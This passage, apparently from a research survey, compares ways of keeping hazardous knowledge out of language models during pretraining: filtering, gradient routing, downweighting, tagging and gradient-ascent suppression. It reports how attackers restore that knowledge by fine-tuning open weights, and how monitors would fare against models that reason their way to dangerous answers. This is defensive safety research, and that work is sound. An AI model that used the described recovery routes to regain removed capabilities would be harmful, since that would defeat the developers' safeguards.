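Flagging nearly everything suspicious also deletes harmless text, and document filters delete the most. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A filter that flagged fewer documents would have missed a lot of medical text, because only about 23% of documents contained none at all. When filters removed between 3% and 50% of the corpus, token filtering reduced the model's medical capability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to its biology capability.

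Filtering does most of its unintended damage to the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured their models' loss on correct exam answers, which rises as a model gives those answers less probability. At about 1 billion parameters, document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical answers and 0.44 on biology answers. Token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine, and the loss on general questions barely changed. Chen and colleagues likewise found that an over-aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. An average over many subjects can hide this damage, but the researchers who most need the model's help with those subjects will notice it.

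Some of the text is lost because it is dual-use, not because it was mislabeled. A paper on how a virus enters cells may help both a vaccine designer and an attacker, and even a perfect classifier would have to either keep it or remove it. Rathi and Radford say that such material is hard to filter correctly. They suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users one with the full knowledge. The developer wouldn't have to train the second model from scratch, because most of the effect of filtering comes from early in training, and later training could add the dual-use material back.

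Deleting text also does more harm when there is little of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filters that developers use to improve quality, not safety. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and on the portions that five standard filters kept, which ranged from 2% to 50% of the sample. Each model could repeat its data as many times as was useful. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did better on the full sample than on any filtered version. The larger models even improved when the researchers added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order.

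For now, few developers are in that position. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on text selected by a standard quality filter at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is the limit and text is plentiful. Under those conditions, a developer can also replace what a safety filter deletes, which is typically a few percent of a corpus and far less than a quality filter removes. But specialist text runs out long before general web text does, so a developer who deletes a tenth of all published virology can't replace it with more virology. And a filter that flags half the corpus, the extreme of Rathi and Radford's range, removes half of the larger model's intended training text.

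### Very capable models and the text that slips through

The reply to bad labels assumes that large models learn well from limited harmless text. The same ability would help them learn from hazardous text that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise this worry themselves and suggest that the benefit of filtering could follow a U-shape, in which filters work better as models grow, until a model is capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slipped through. Such a model might also learn from a few examples it finds with a search tool, in which case no amount of filtering would help.

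The experiments so far show no such turn, but they used far less compute than current models. Rathi and Radford's largest run used about 4 × 10^20 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Mohri and colleagues put today's largest runs at about 5 × 10^26, more than a million times as many. Mohri and colleagues' result with shuffled documents gives some reason for concern, because the larger models benefited from text that had lost its word order, and a token filter also leaves fragments behind. However, those models improved at predicting ordinary text, which is very different from working out a laboratory method from fragments.

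Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be worth doing if the U-shape appeared. A model that never learned a subject would have to reason at length to answer a dangerous request, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect it. That would help a company that runs the model on its own servers and can read its reasoning, but it wouldn't help with an open-weight model, which anyone can run without a monitor.

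## The case for routing hazardous text into removable parts of the model

When a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole network learns from it. Supporters of gradient routing argue that a miss does much less harm under their method, because most of what the model learns from missed text ends up in weights that the developer later deletes. The method somewhat weakens the model, because some of the training goes into the deleted weights.

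### How the method works

Cloud and colleagues called their version Expand, Route, Ablate. The developer first adds extra neurons to a few chosen layers. On flagged tokens, the training program reduces or even reverses the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so most of the learning goes into the extra neurons. After training, the developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly trains the model on harmless text to repair the damage from the deletion.

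Deleting the set-aside neurons can severely damage a model's general ability. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 virology-related tokens, such as "RNA" and "influenza", to these neurons. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the deletion hurt general ability more than virology. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and 20 steps on two virology samples, after which the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text.

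Selective Gradient Masking, the version by Shilov and colleagues, has the network practice without the set-aside part during training, so it needs no repair stage. A language model is a stack of blocks. Each contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a layer of units that processes each position separately. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues set aside 1 of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 units in every block. As outlined earlier, the label on a piece of text determines how the model trains on it:

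| Label | Set-aside part during the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | On | Set-aside weights only |
| No confident label | On | All weights |
| Confidently safe | Off | Retained weights only |

The two versions also block updates at different points. Suppose a layer turns its input x into unit activations h = σ(W₁x), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and then into an output y = W₂h. If g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to y, the gradients for the rest of the layer are

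∂L/∂W₂ = g hᵀ,  ∂L/∂h = W₂ᵀ g,  ∂L/∂W₁ = (∂L/∂h ⊙ σ′(W₁x)) xᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Cloud and colleagues masked activation gradients, which means setting ∂L/∂h to zero for the retained units. This stops those units' incoming weights, in W₁, from learning. But ∂L/∂h doesn't appear in the formula for W₂, so the units' outgoing weights go on learning from hazardous text. The mask also cuts off part of the signal that should flow back through the retained units to earlier layers, so the weights that do learn get distorted gradients.

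Shilov and colleagues masked parameter gradients instead. Their program computes every gradient, then discards those for retained weights just before the update. This closes the leak through W₂ and leaves the other gradients correct. They also masked every block, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers and let the rest train on all the data. The difference was large in their Wikipedia experiment, where the older method finished with losses that a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through its training.

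### Why unflagged text goes to the removable part

Cloud and colleagues attribute absorption to features that form in the set-aside part of the model when flagged text is routed there. These features help predict text about the flagged subject. They are also active when the model trains on unflagged text about the same subject, where they already improve its predictions. The remaining error is small, so training does little to build the same features in the rest of the network.

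In one test of this idea, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the token "California", confining what the model learned from it to a single internal dimension. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

Absorption requires the set-aside part to be active on unflagged text. In the experiment on children's stories about forests, Cloud and colleagues also tried the DEMix architecture, which sends each text through only one of two modules. Unflagged forest stories went through the module they intended to keep, so deleting the other module removed nothing unless every forest story had a label. As the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out, the set-aside part must also be big enough to hold the knowledge. Otherwise the model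 has to store some of it elsewhere.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a related explanation for a design that doesn't mask gradients. Some neurons are active on every document, while each source of text also activates its own small selection from a large pool. Both groups receive the same signal from a fact that appears in only one source. But the shared neurons also receive interfering updates from every other document. The source's own neurons receive far fewer, so they learn the fact first. The shared neurons then stop receiving a signal to learn it, and whatever they had picked up fades.

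Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They turned off all masking, ran test stories through the finished model, and measured the gradient for each part of the network relative to the size of its weights. The gradients from Spanish stories were mostly in the set-aside weights, and those from English stories were mostly in the retained weights. The set-aside weights also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English.

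The separation was much weaker in the retained weights, where updates from Spanish were only slightly smaller than updates from English. This is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish these models kept after the deletion. Shilov and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an update's direction matters as well as its size. For example, updates in inconsistent directions could cancel out. They had also trained this model with perfect labels, so the measurement shows where a stray Spanish story would go once the separation exists, but not how the separation forms when many labels are missing. In 2026, Roland and colleagues still listed whether absorption explains routing's advantage as an open question.

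### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The main test of missed labels used a 64-million-parameter model and 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in a Spanish translation by the language model Claude 3 Haiku. Shilov and colleagues marked a quarter of the English as confidently safe. They put the rest of the English in the unlabeled pool, along with whatever share of the Spanish they treated as missed. For the filtered models, they deleted the flagged Spanish and trained on everything else.

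Missing even a small share of the Spanish text sharply reduced the filtered models' loss on Spanish, which means they had learned some of the language. The routed models' loss fell more slowly as the share of missed text grew. Selective Gradient Masking removed more knowledge of Spanish than both filtering and the older routing method at every miss rate above zero. When 1% of the Spanish text was missed, the model trained with it almost matched one trained with a perfect filter.

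However, the routed model was worse at English. At that miss rate, it finished at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. A generally weaker model would also be worse at Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods at equal English loss throughout training and found that the routed model still had higher Spanish loss.

Spanish made up about 60% of this corpus, which makes the test unusually hard for filters. Removing that much text shrinks the corpus, so a filter that misses 1% of the Spanish leaves it at 2.5% of its original share. At the same miss rate, a rare hazard would fall to about 1% of its original share.

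Shilov and colleagues then varied recall and the false-positive rate together. Filtering matched routing at removing Spanish only when recall was perfect. Routing's advantage was greatest when recall was between 40% and 80%. It reduced English performance most when the classifier caught most of the Spanish and raised few false alarms. Routing therefore helps most when a developer has a mediocre classifier. A developer with an excellent one gains less and loses more performance elsewhere, and would have to decide whether limiting the effect of the last few percent of missed text justifies that loss.

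In all these runs, the missed Spanish was a random sample, and none of it went into the confidently safe pool. The experiment therefore didn't test the most harmful mistake under this method, which is confidently labeling hazardous text as safe and so preventing absorption. A developer can make this mistake rarer by marking only a small amount of carefully checked text as safe. In the tests that varied both error rates, Shilov and colleagues marked only 10% of the English as safe.

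### The leakage rate

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much a routed model learns from the text that the classifier misses. They first trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish to get a curve of Spanish loss against Spanish tokens. They used this curve to find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match a routed model's Spanish loss. The leakage rate is that number divided by the number of unflagged Spanish tokens the routed model saw. For a filtered model, the rate is 1 by definition, because it learns from missed text just as an ordinary model does.

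With a fifth of the Spanish unflagged, the routed model saw 144 million unflagged tokens and learned as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000. The leakage rate is

λ = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7%. We can express this as the recall that a filter would need to do equally well. If r is the classifier's recall, the routed model learns as much as if a filter had missed a share λ(1 − r) of the hazardous text, so the equivalent recall is

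1 − λ(1 − r) = 1 − 0.0067 × 0.2 ≈ 99.87%.

Routing with an 80% classifier therefore removed as much Spanish as filtering with a 99.87% one. In the earlier example of a trillion-token corpus, a filter with 98% recall let through 20 million hazardous tokens. At the same leakage rate as with Spanish, a routed model would learn as much from these as an ordinary model would from 134,000 tokens. But the set-aside part would have far less flagged text to learn from for a rare hazard than it had for Spanish, and the leakage rate could be different.

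These leakage rates may also be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss and makes leakage look smaller even if some of the knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by fitting an adjustment for each token after the deletion, but they left the correction out here to simplify the comparison between model sizes. Any general damage from routing would also raise the Spanish loss and have the same effect on measured leakage.

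They repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters and found that the larger models leaked less at every miss rate. In the largest, the leakage rate stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unflagged. The larger models leaked less even though the part set aside to absorb the Spanish was a smaller share of the network. It had 64 units per block at every size, which was an eighth of each block's units in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest.

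Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with the poisoning results, which suggest that filters need higher recall as models grow. However, a falling leakage rate doesn't guarantee that the total amount of leaked hazardous knowledge falls too. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so at a fixed miss rate its training data also contained about eight times as much unflagged Spanish. The total would fall only if the leakage rate dropped by more than a factor of eight between the smallest and largest models.

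### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment used 254-million-parameter models, and its label errors came from a real classifier, Wikipedia's own, which labeled 3.7% of the tokens as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared routing with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they used the computation freed by filtering to train more on the remaining text.

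The results are easiest to compare as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model could match the treated model's loss with 95% less compute. A penalty p corresponds to a compute slowdown of 1/(1 − p), so a 95% penalty is a 20× slowdown. A negative penalty means that the treated model did better than the unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology | Neighboring subjects | General knowledge |
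|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The paper reports routing's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The gap between routing and the weak filter is wider, about 15 percentage points, because the filtered models got extra training on general text.

On biology, the penalties correspond to slowdowns of about 20, 25 and 100. The last figure, for routing, is the least certain. Shilov and colleagues based these conversions on unfiltered models of 34 to 254 million parameters, and a slowdown of 100 corresponds to a model of about 25 million, below that range. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since a penalty of 98.5% would be a slowdown of only 67.

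Routing beat the strict filter on both biology and neighboring subjects, which suggests that it kept much of the medicine and chemistry while absorbing the biology inside those articles. The comparison with the weak filter is less clear, because that filter already had a 95% penalty on biology and did far less damage to neighboring subjects. Shilov and colleagues accept that this could make filtering look practical, but they argue that loss is only a proxy for capability and that a frontier model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Their own models were too small to score meaningfully on tests of dangerous knowledge.

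They checked whether the higher loss on biology came from a few extreme tokens and found that it was spread broadly across the text. The comparison with filtering also gave similar results when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the target.

The routed model resisted adversarial fine-tuning about as well as the filtered ones. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU reached that level after 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and routed models each needed 92 million.

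Routing's small lead over the weak filter disappeared in a fairer comparison. The routed model started with worse general knowledge, which could have slowed its recovery, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same general loss. The routed model then recovered biology in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one. It also improved faster at the start, which they interpret as a sign that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed. Absorption raised the biology loss after the deletion, but the knowledge was no harder to restore than if the developer had deleted the biology articles.

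In principle, one routed training run could also produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. But the strictest version of the method learned biology poorly even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. A looser version, which let biology text update more of the shared weights, cut that penalty to 30%. After the deletion, its penalty was 88%, or about an 8-fold slowdown, compared with a 20-fold slowdown for the weak filter. A developer who wants both models from one run may have to accept weaker removal than simple filtering gives.

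### Larger models and other designs

Roland and colleagues, whose filtering results appeared earlier, also ran the largest pretraining test of routing. Their method adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a subject always updates that subject's modules, but it updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in their main runs). Deleting a subject's modules removes that subject from the model, so a single training run can produce models with any combination of the sensitive subjects.

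Roland and colleagues varied the share of sensitive text that reaches the shared weights, from none to all, in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. As the share rose, removal became less effective, but the model did better on general stories. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss, so a lower ratio on a removed topic means better removal. The ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics and from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories.

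With complete labels, routing matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. So did a simpler approach, which trains a filtered model and then teaches each subject to a small add-on called an adapter. When every label is right, routing's main benefit is therefore that the developer trains one model instead of one for each combination of subjects, and adapters also avoid much of that extra training.

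Routing removed more of the targeted knowledge than filtering or adapters when Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training text. With filtering and adapters, they treated the unlabeled text as ordinary, and with routing, they trained on it with every module active. In 400-million-parameter models, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 for filtering and adapters and 0.60 for routing. General performance was slightly lower with routing, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. The test is evidence of absorption in a model six times the size of Shilov and colleagues' largest bilingual model, with each hazard making up only about 0.25% of the corpus.

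Even so, a ratio of 0.60 is less than a twofold slowdown, which means the routed model had still learned a good deal about the removed subjects. Some of that was general skill at reading scientific text, which even a perfect filter would leave intact. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink the modules to make routing work well in this test, and they ran the test at only one model size. Their larger models all had complete labels, so the evidence that leakage falls with scale still comes entirely from models of 64 million parameters or fewer. They also note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to any Claude model.

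Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, also adapted routing to models that had already finished pretraining. They used mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. They copied the experts whose use rose most on hazardous text compared with general text, trained the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, and then deleted the copies. A light round of RMU removed some of the remaining hazardous knowledge. In a 35-billion-parameter model, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP by 48 points and changed the score on a broad knowledge test by less than 3 points.

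This evidence comes from a large model and measures knowledge instead of loss. The treated model also regained relatively little hazardous knowledge during 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. Its biology score rose from 32% to 43%, compared with a rise from 44% to 78% for a model treated with RMU alone. But Jin and colleagues kept the removable experts in place during this fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards. The result shows that a developer can continue training before release without bringing much of the hazardous knowledge back. An attacker would start from the released model, which no longer has those experts to absorb the new learning.

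Jin and colleagues also sorted text by the corpus it came from, so their main results provide little evidence about missed labels. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used faulty labels with an 8-billion-parameter model, but they were removing bad behavior learned after pretraining rather than knowledge.

The design by Ghosal and colleagues could avoid some labeling mistakes because the developer only has to record where each text came from, and doesn't have to decide what is hazardous before training. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, each of about 6 million articles had its own selection of 100 neurons per layer from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's neurons removed the facts found only in that article and kept those it shared with others, much like retraining without the article. A developer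 who discovered a hazardous document after training could switch off its neurons in the same way.

Switching off one document's neurons works less well for knowledge that appears in many places. The shared neurons learn what several sources have in common, so a widely repeated fact survives when one article's neurons are switched off. Grouping documents by topic helps. When Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books as one source, switching off its neurons matched a model that had never seen the books, and the knowledge was just as slow to return under fine-tuning. But those books are easy to identify. To group every text on a dangerous subject, a developer would again need a classifier, and any dangerous documents it put in the wrong group would train neurons that the developer keeps.

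## Downweighting, tagging or training against flagged text

A developer can also keep flagged text in the training data and change what the model learns from it, without setting aside part of the network for it. Downweighting makes the text count for less, tagging attaches a warning to it, and suppression trains the model to predict it badly. Under all three, the model still trains as usual on hazardous text that the classifier misses. Wrongly flagging benign text does little harm under downweighting but can do serious damage under suppression.

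### Downweighting

Written out, the weighted loss is

L = −(1/N) Σₜ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the weight wₜ is 1 for an unflagged token, including a missed one, and a smaller number, w, for a flagged one. Setting w to zero gives loss masking. If a weight of 0.1 is as good as keeping a tenth of the examples, as Marosi and Antal found in chess, then for a rare hazard the model learns from a share

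f = (1 − r) + wr

of the original hazardous text, where r is recall. The first term is the text that the classifier missed, and the second is what the weight lets through from the text it caught.

The second term is often larger. At 98% recall and a weight of 0.1, it is nearly five times the first. In the earlier trillion-token example, the developer would leak the equivalent of another 98 million hazardous tokens to keep the equivalent of 125 million harmless ones. The added leak is smaller than the original only if w is below (1 − r)/r, a limit that falls as recall rises, from 0.25 at 80% recall to about 0.02 at 98%.

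The weight can also depend on the classifier's confidence, so that text flagged with near certainty counts for almost nothing and doubtful text counts for perhaps half. *MuCPT* (2025) used a similar scheme to improve the quality of training text about music. It divides each token's loss by that token's loss under a reference model trained on a high-quality sample. Tokens that the reference model predicts poorly then count for less, whereas an earlier method dropped them.

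Graded weights sound like an obvious improvement on a hard cut, but often they aren't. Suppose that only two totals matter, the weight on harmless text and the weight on hazardous text, and that a higher score always means a higher chance of hazard. Starting from any graded scheme, the developer can shift weight from higher-scoring text to lower-scoring text while holding the harmless total fixed, and the hazardous total will fall. When no more shifts are possible, the result is a hard cut. (Statisticians know this as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

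Graded weights can work better than a hard cutoff when it matters which subjects the remaining text covers, as well as how much text remains. A hard cutoff may remove a whole subject, such as the basic biology of viruses, because all of its text gets middling scores. If a model can learn most of the subject from a tenth of that text, a weight of 0.1 preserves most of the text's value. Hazardous text with the same scores also keeps a tenth of its weight, so the method helps only if the dangerous skill takes more text to learn than the harmless subject does. Some schemes also correct the weights for the classifier's estimated error rates, but no weight based on the score alone can separate a hazardous document from a harmless one with the same score.

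*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested graded weights on undesirable text. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, trying to stop them from producing insults, personal information or badly formatted code. One method gave each sentence a weight of exp(R/β), where R is minus the classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence is toxic, and β controls how much the score matters. It reduced toxic output only slightly and made the model noticeably worse in general. The weights may have been too mild. With β = 1, the value they used for toxicity, even a sentence with an estimated toxicity probability of 1 kept e⁻¹, or 37%, of its weight.

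### Tagging

The best method in that study was conditional training. It puts a "good" marker before every sentence that scores well and a "bad" marker before the others, then trains the model on all the text with the ordinary loss. The model learns to write differently after each marker. When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker and, for ordinary prose, blocks it from producing either marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well as an ordinarily trained one on general language tests. Filtering also reduced undesirable output well, but on two of the three tasks it lowered general ability more than any other method did.

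A toxic sentence that the classifier misses gets the "good" marker, so the model learns it as an example of how to write in normal use, just as a model trained on filtered data would. The model still learns the content of a harmless sentence flagged by mistake, but it becomes less likely to write anything similar after the "good" marker.

Korbak and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of the classifier's labeling mistakes, because the same classifier labeled the training text and scored the model's output. A kind of insult it didn't recognize would have been marked "good" in training and scored as clean in the test. They also left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which did negligible harm. But the model always started from the "good" marker when generating text, so this result doesn't show what happens when toxic sentences carry that marker.

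In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a program that inserted a special warning token only into passages it had flagged as harmful. The token appeared at random positions and made up 5% of each flagged passage. To use the tags, they wrote Safe Beam Search, which keeps several candidate continuations of the model's output, checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. They also rewrote harmful web pages as educational text and added examples of refusals and moral lessons.

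Maini and colleagues measured how often attempts to get harmful answers from 1.7-billion-parameter models succeeded. After standard safety training, the success rate was below 2% for every model. Fine-tuning the models on harmless math problems then undid much of that training. The rate rose to 38.8% for the ordinary model and 23.0% for the model with rewritten and added text, but only to 8.3% when tags and Safe Beam Search were also used. It was about 30% when the tags were introduced only after pretraining. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the tags from that of the search, which anyone who has the weights can leave out.

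The same experiments offer a reason to keep some flagged text. A model pretrained only on the text with the safest score did worse than the ordinary model, with a success rate of 43.8%. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has the knowledge to fulfil them.

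### What an untagged document teaches

Under this scheme, the model treats untagged text as normal. From an untagged page of instructions for making a weapon, the model learns both the instructions and that such text can appear without a tag. If the classifier misses 2% of harmful pages at random, the missing tags hardly matter, because the model still predicts the tag in nearly all harmful text. A systematic error is much worse. If the classifier never recognizes harmful advice written in slang, the model learns that this kind of text never carries the tag. Safe Beam Search, which discards the candidates most likely to lead to a tag, may then steer the model towards such text.

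False alarms make the search avoid harmless text too, such as ordinary chemistry if the classifier tags a lot of it. Maini and colleagues accepted more false alarms to catch more harmful text, scoring each document with two classifiers and taking the higher score. Their safety-pretrained model was still at least as helpful as the ordinary one on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Tagging can't remove dangerous knowledge, however accurate the tags are, because the model trains on every flagged document at full weight. Someone with an open-weight model can put the "bad" marker in the prompt and have the model continue from it. Tags are better suited to behavior, such as insults or deception, where the developer cares about what the model does by default.

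Recent versions of the idea mostly concern behavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows the model misaligned text only when a quarantine marker appears in its instructions, along with documents explaining that the marker denotes a special training mode. This is meant to keep the bad behavior tied to the marker. If the classifier missed a misaligned example, the example would appear without the marker, and the model would learn from it how to behave in ordinary use. *Steerable by Design* (2026) replaces the two markers with a large vocabulary of features, which a separate part of the network feeds to the model so that the controls keep working when the surrounding text conflicts with them. The larger vocabulary also requires more labels to be correct.

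Flagging a harmless document by mistake matters less if the developer adds a comment to flagged text instead of a warning. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran Maini and colleagues' classifier on a corpus of 500 billion tokens and treated 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. They inserted a short first-person reflection on the content, based on a written set of values, into each flagged document. They did the same for an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text, so a harmless document flagged by mistake got the same treatment as millions of other harmless documents. Their 3-billion-parameter models resisted jailbreaks better than either an unmodified model or one trained without the harmful documents.

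### Training against flagged text

Korbak and colleagues also tried "unlikelihood" training, which teaches a model to give a low probability to each token in a flagged sentence. This greatly reduced toxic output but barely affected how much personal information models produced or how they formatted code. The less toxic model also did very badly on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

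In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi combined this idea with filtering, to make medical knowledge harder to restore. They ranked web documents by how medical they were and removed the top 20% of the corpus, measured in tokens. They then used the top 5% as negative examples. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of update are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text),

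where θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss, η for the learning rate and c for the strength of suppression. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent, which raises the loss. One suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps added about 2% to the computation. The ordinary steps in between help to protect the model's other abilities.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, was applied here to models already trained on filtered data.

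| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1× |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1× |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5× |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4× |

The side effects were fairly small. At the largest size, the loss on correct biology answers rose by 0.59, somewhat more than with document filtering alone but much less than with token filtering. Timing mattered a great deal. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same documents to apply gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter model, an attacker needed only 1.06 times as much text as after filtering.

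2.09 million tokens is only a few hundred research papers, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and an attacker who can download the weights can usually get that many papers too. Some medical knowledge was slower to return, though. When the suppressed 521-million-parameter model had caught up on prose, its loss on correct medical answers was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.54 for the filtered model at the same point.

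### How label errors affect suppression

Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier to filter documents and to choose negative examples, but with different thresholds. They set the filter's threshold low, so that it caught 99% of medical documents, though only 45% of what it removed was medical. They set the threshold for negative examples high, so that 94% of them were medical, but they included only 51% of all medical documents. The filter removed nearly all of the rest, and the model trained normally on the 1% of medical documents that it missed.

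Suppression can counter what the model learns from that last 1% only if its effect spreads beyond the documents it uses. There is some evidence that it does, since the model also got worse at predicting research papers and answering medical exam questions even though the negative examples were web pages. In the smallest model, suppression made recovery harder even when the researchers left all the medical text in the corpus, although it worked much better with filtering. The researchers suspect that a larger model might have enough capacity to learn the medicine anyway. These results don't show that suppression would work on a branch of medicine that the classifier systematically overlooked, since that branch would be missing from the negative examples and present in the ordinary training text.

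Wrongly flagging a harmless document does more harm when the model trains against flagged text than when a filter removes it, because the model learns to get worse at predicting the document instead of just not learning from it. If the error rates for documents also hold for tokens, the largest model trained against about 25 million tokens of harmless text and trained normally on about 23 million tokens of missed medical text.

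As with filtering, a test on general text can miss damage to neighboring subjects. In one of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a 113-million-parameter model's loss on biology rose by 25.6 when ordinary and suppression steps shared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, compared with 0.57 when the averages were separate. Its loss on general text hardly changed in either case. Suppressing only the medical tokens within each document reduced the damage to biology somewhat but made the medical knowledge easier to restore.

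Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of the classifier, so we can only reason about how much these errors matter in practice. Rathi and Radford's method of deliberately flipping labels could settle the question. Corrupting the filter's labels in some runs and the negative examples in others would show which kind of error does more harm.

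## The case that perfect labels would not be enough

Even with a perfect classifier, a model could still learn about the hazard from the rest of the corpus. When *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* announced the *Deep Ignorance* results on a web forum, one reader replied that a model with no bomb-making text in its training data might still work out how to build a bomb from general physics and chemistry. The reader added that ordinary text, such as novels and news reports that mention bombs, contains the "shadows" of harmful knowledge. The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention, but developers can no longer count on that.

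In November 2026, Marosi and Antal measured how much of a skill a model still learns when examples of that skill are withheld from its training data. They studied skills far simpler than bomb-making, so they could label every example exactly and separate what the skill's own examples teach from what the rest of the data teaches.

### Chess models that never learned to answer a check

A chess player whose king is under attack, or in check, must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. Marosi and Antal trained language models on records of online games, with one move per token. The player to move is in check in about 7% of positions. Their method, target thinning, applies loss masking to a chosen fraction of the replies to check. A chess program finds every check, so the method doesn't need a fallible classifier.

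A model's score was the probability it gave to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gave to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack. Because a model gets better at everything as it trains, models were compared at the same background loss, which is the prediction error on positions outside the withheld skill. Keeping only 10% of the replies delayed the skill: a model needed a background loss 0.40 lower to reach a score of 0.70. Dropping the same number of random moves caused no delay.

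A 64-million-parameter model trained without any replies to check gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, versus 2% for a normally trained model. But among legal replies, the move that the first model rated most likely was the one the player made in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% for a random choice.

The untaught model had still read the replies to check, even though it never had to predict them. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models only on the 9% of games in which no check occurs. In held-out games, these models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies to the first check 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models. A harder test used pairs of boards and the same two moves, with only one move legal on the first board and only the other legal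 on the second, so a model that ignored the board would score zero. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for normally trained models.

"Almost as well" therefore applies to choosing among legal replies. Filtering worked fairly well at keeping the models from learning the rule itself. The models that had never seen a check gave only about half of their probability to legal replies, compared with 85% to 91% for the normal models. The filtered models had learned from the remaining games which moves tend to be good and, in part, which squares are dangerous for a king, but not that a player must respond to a check before doing anything else.

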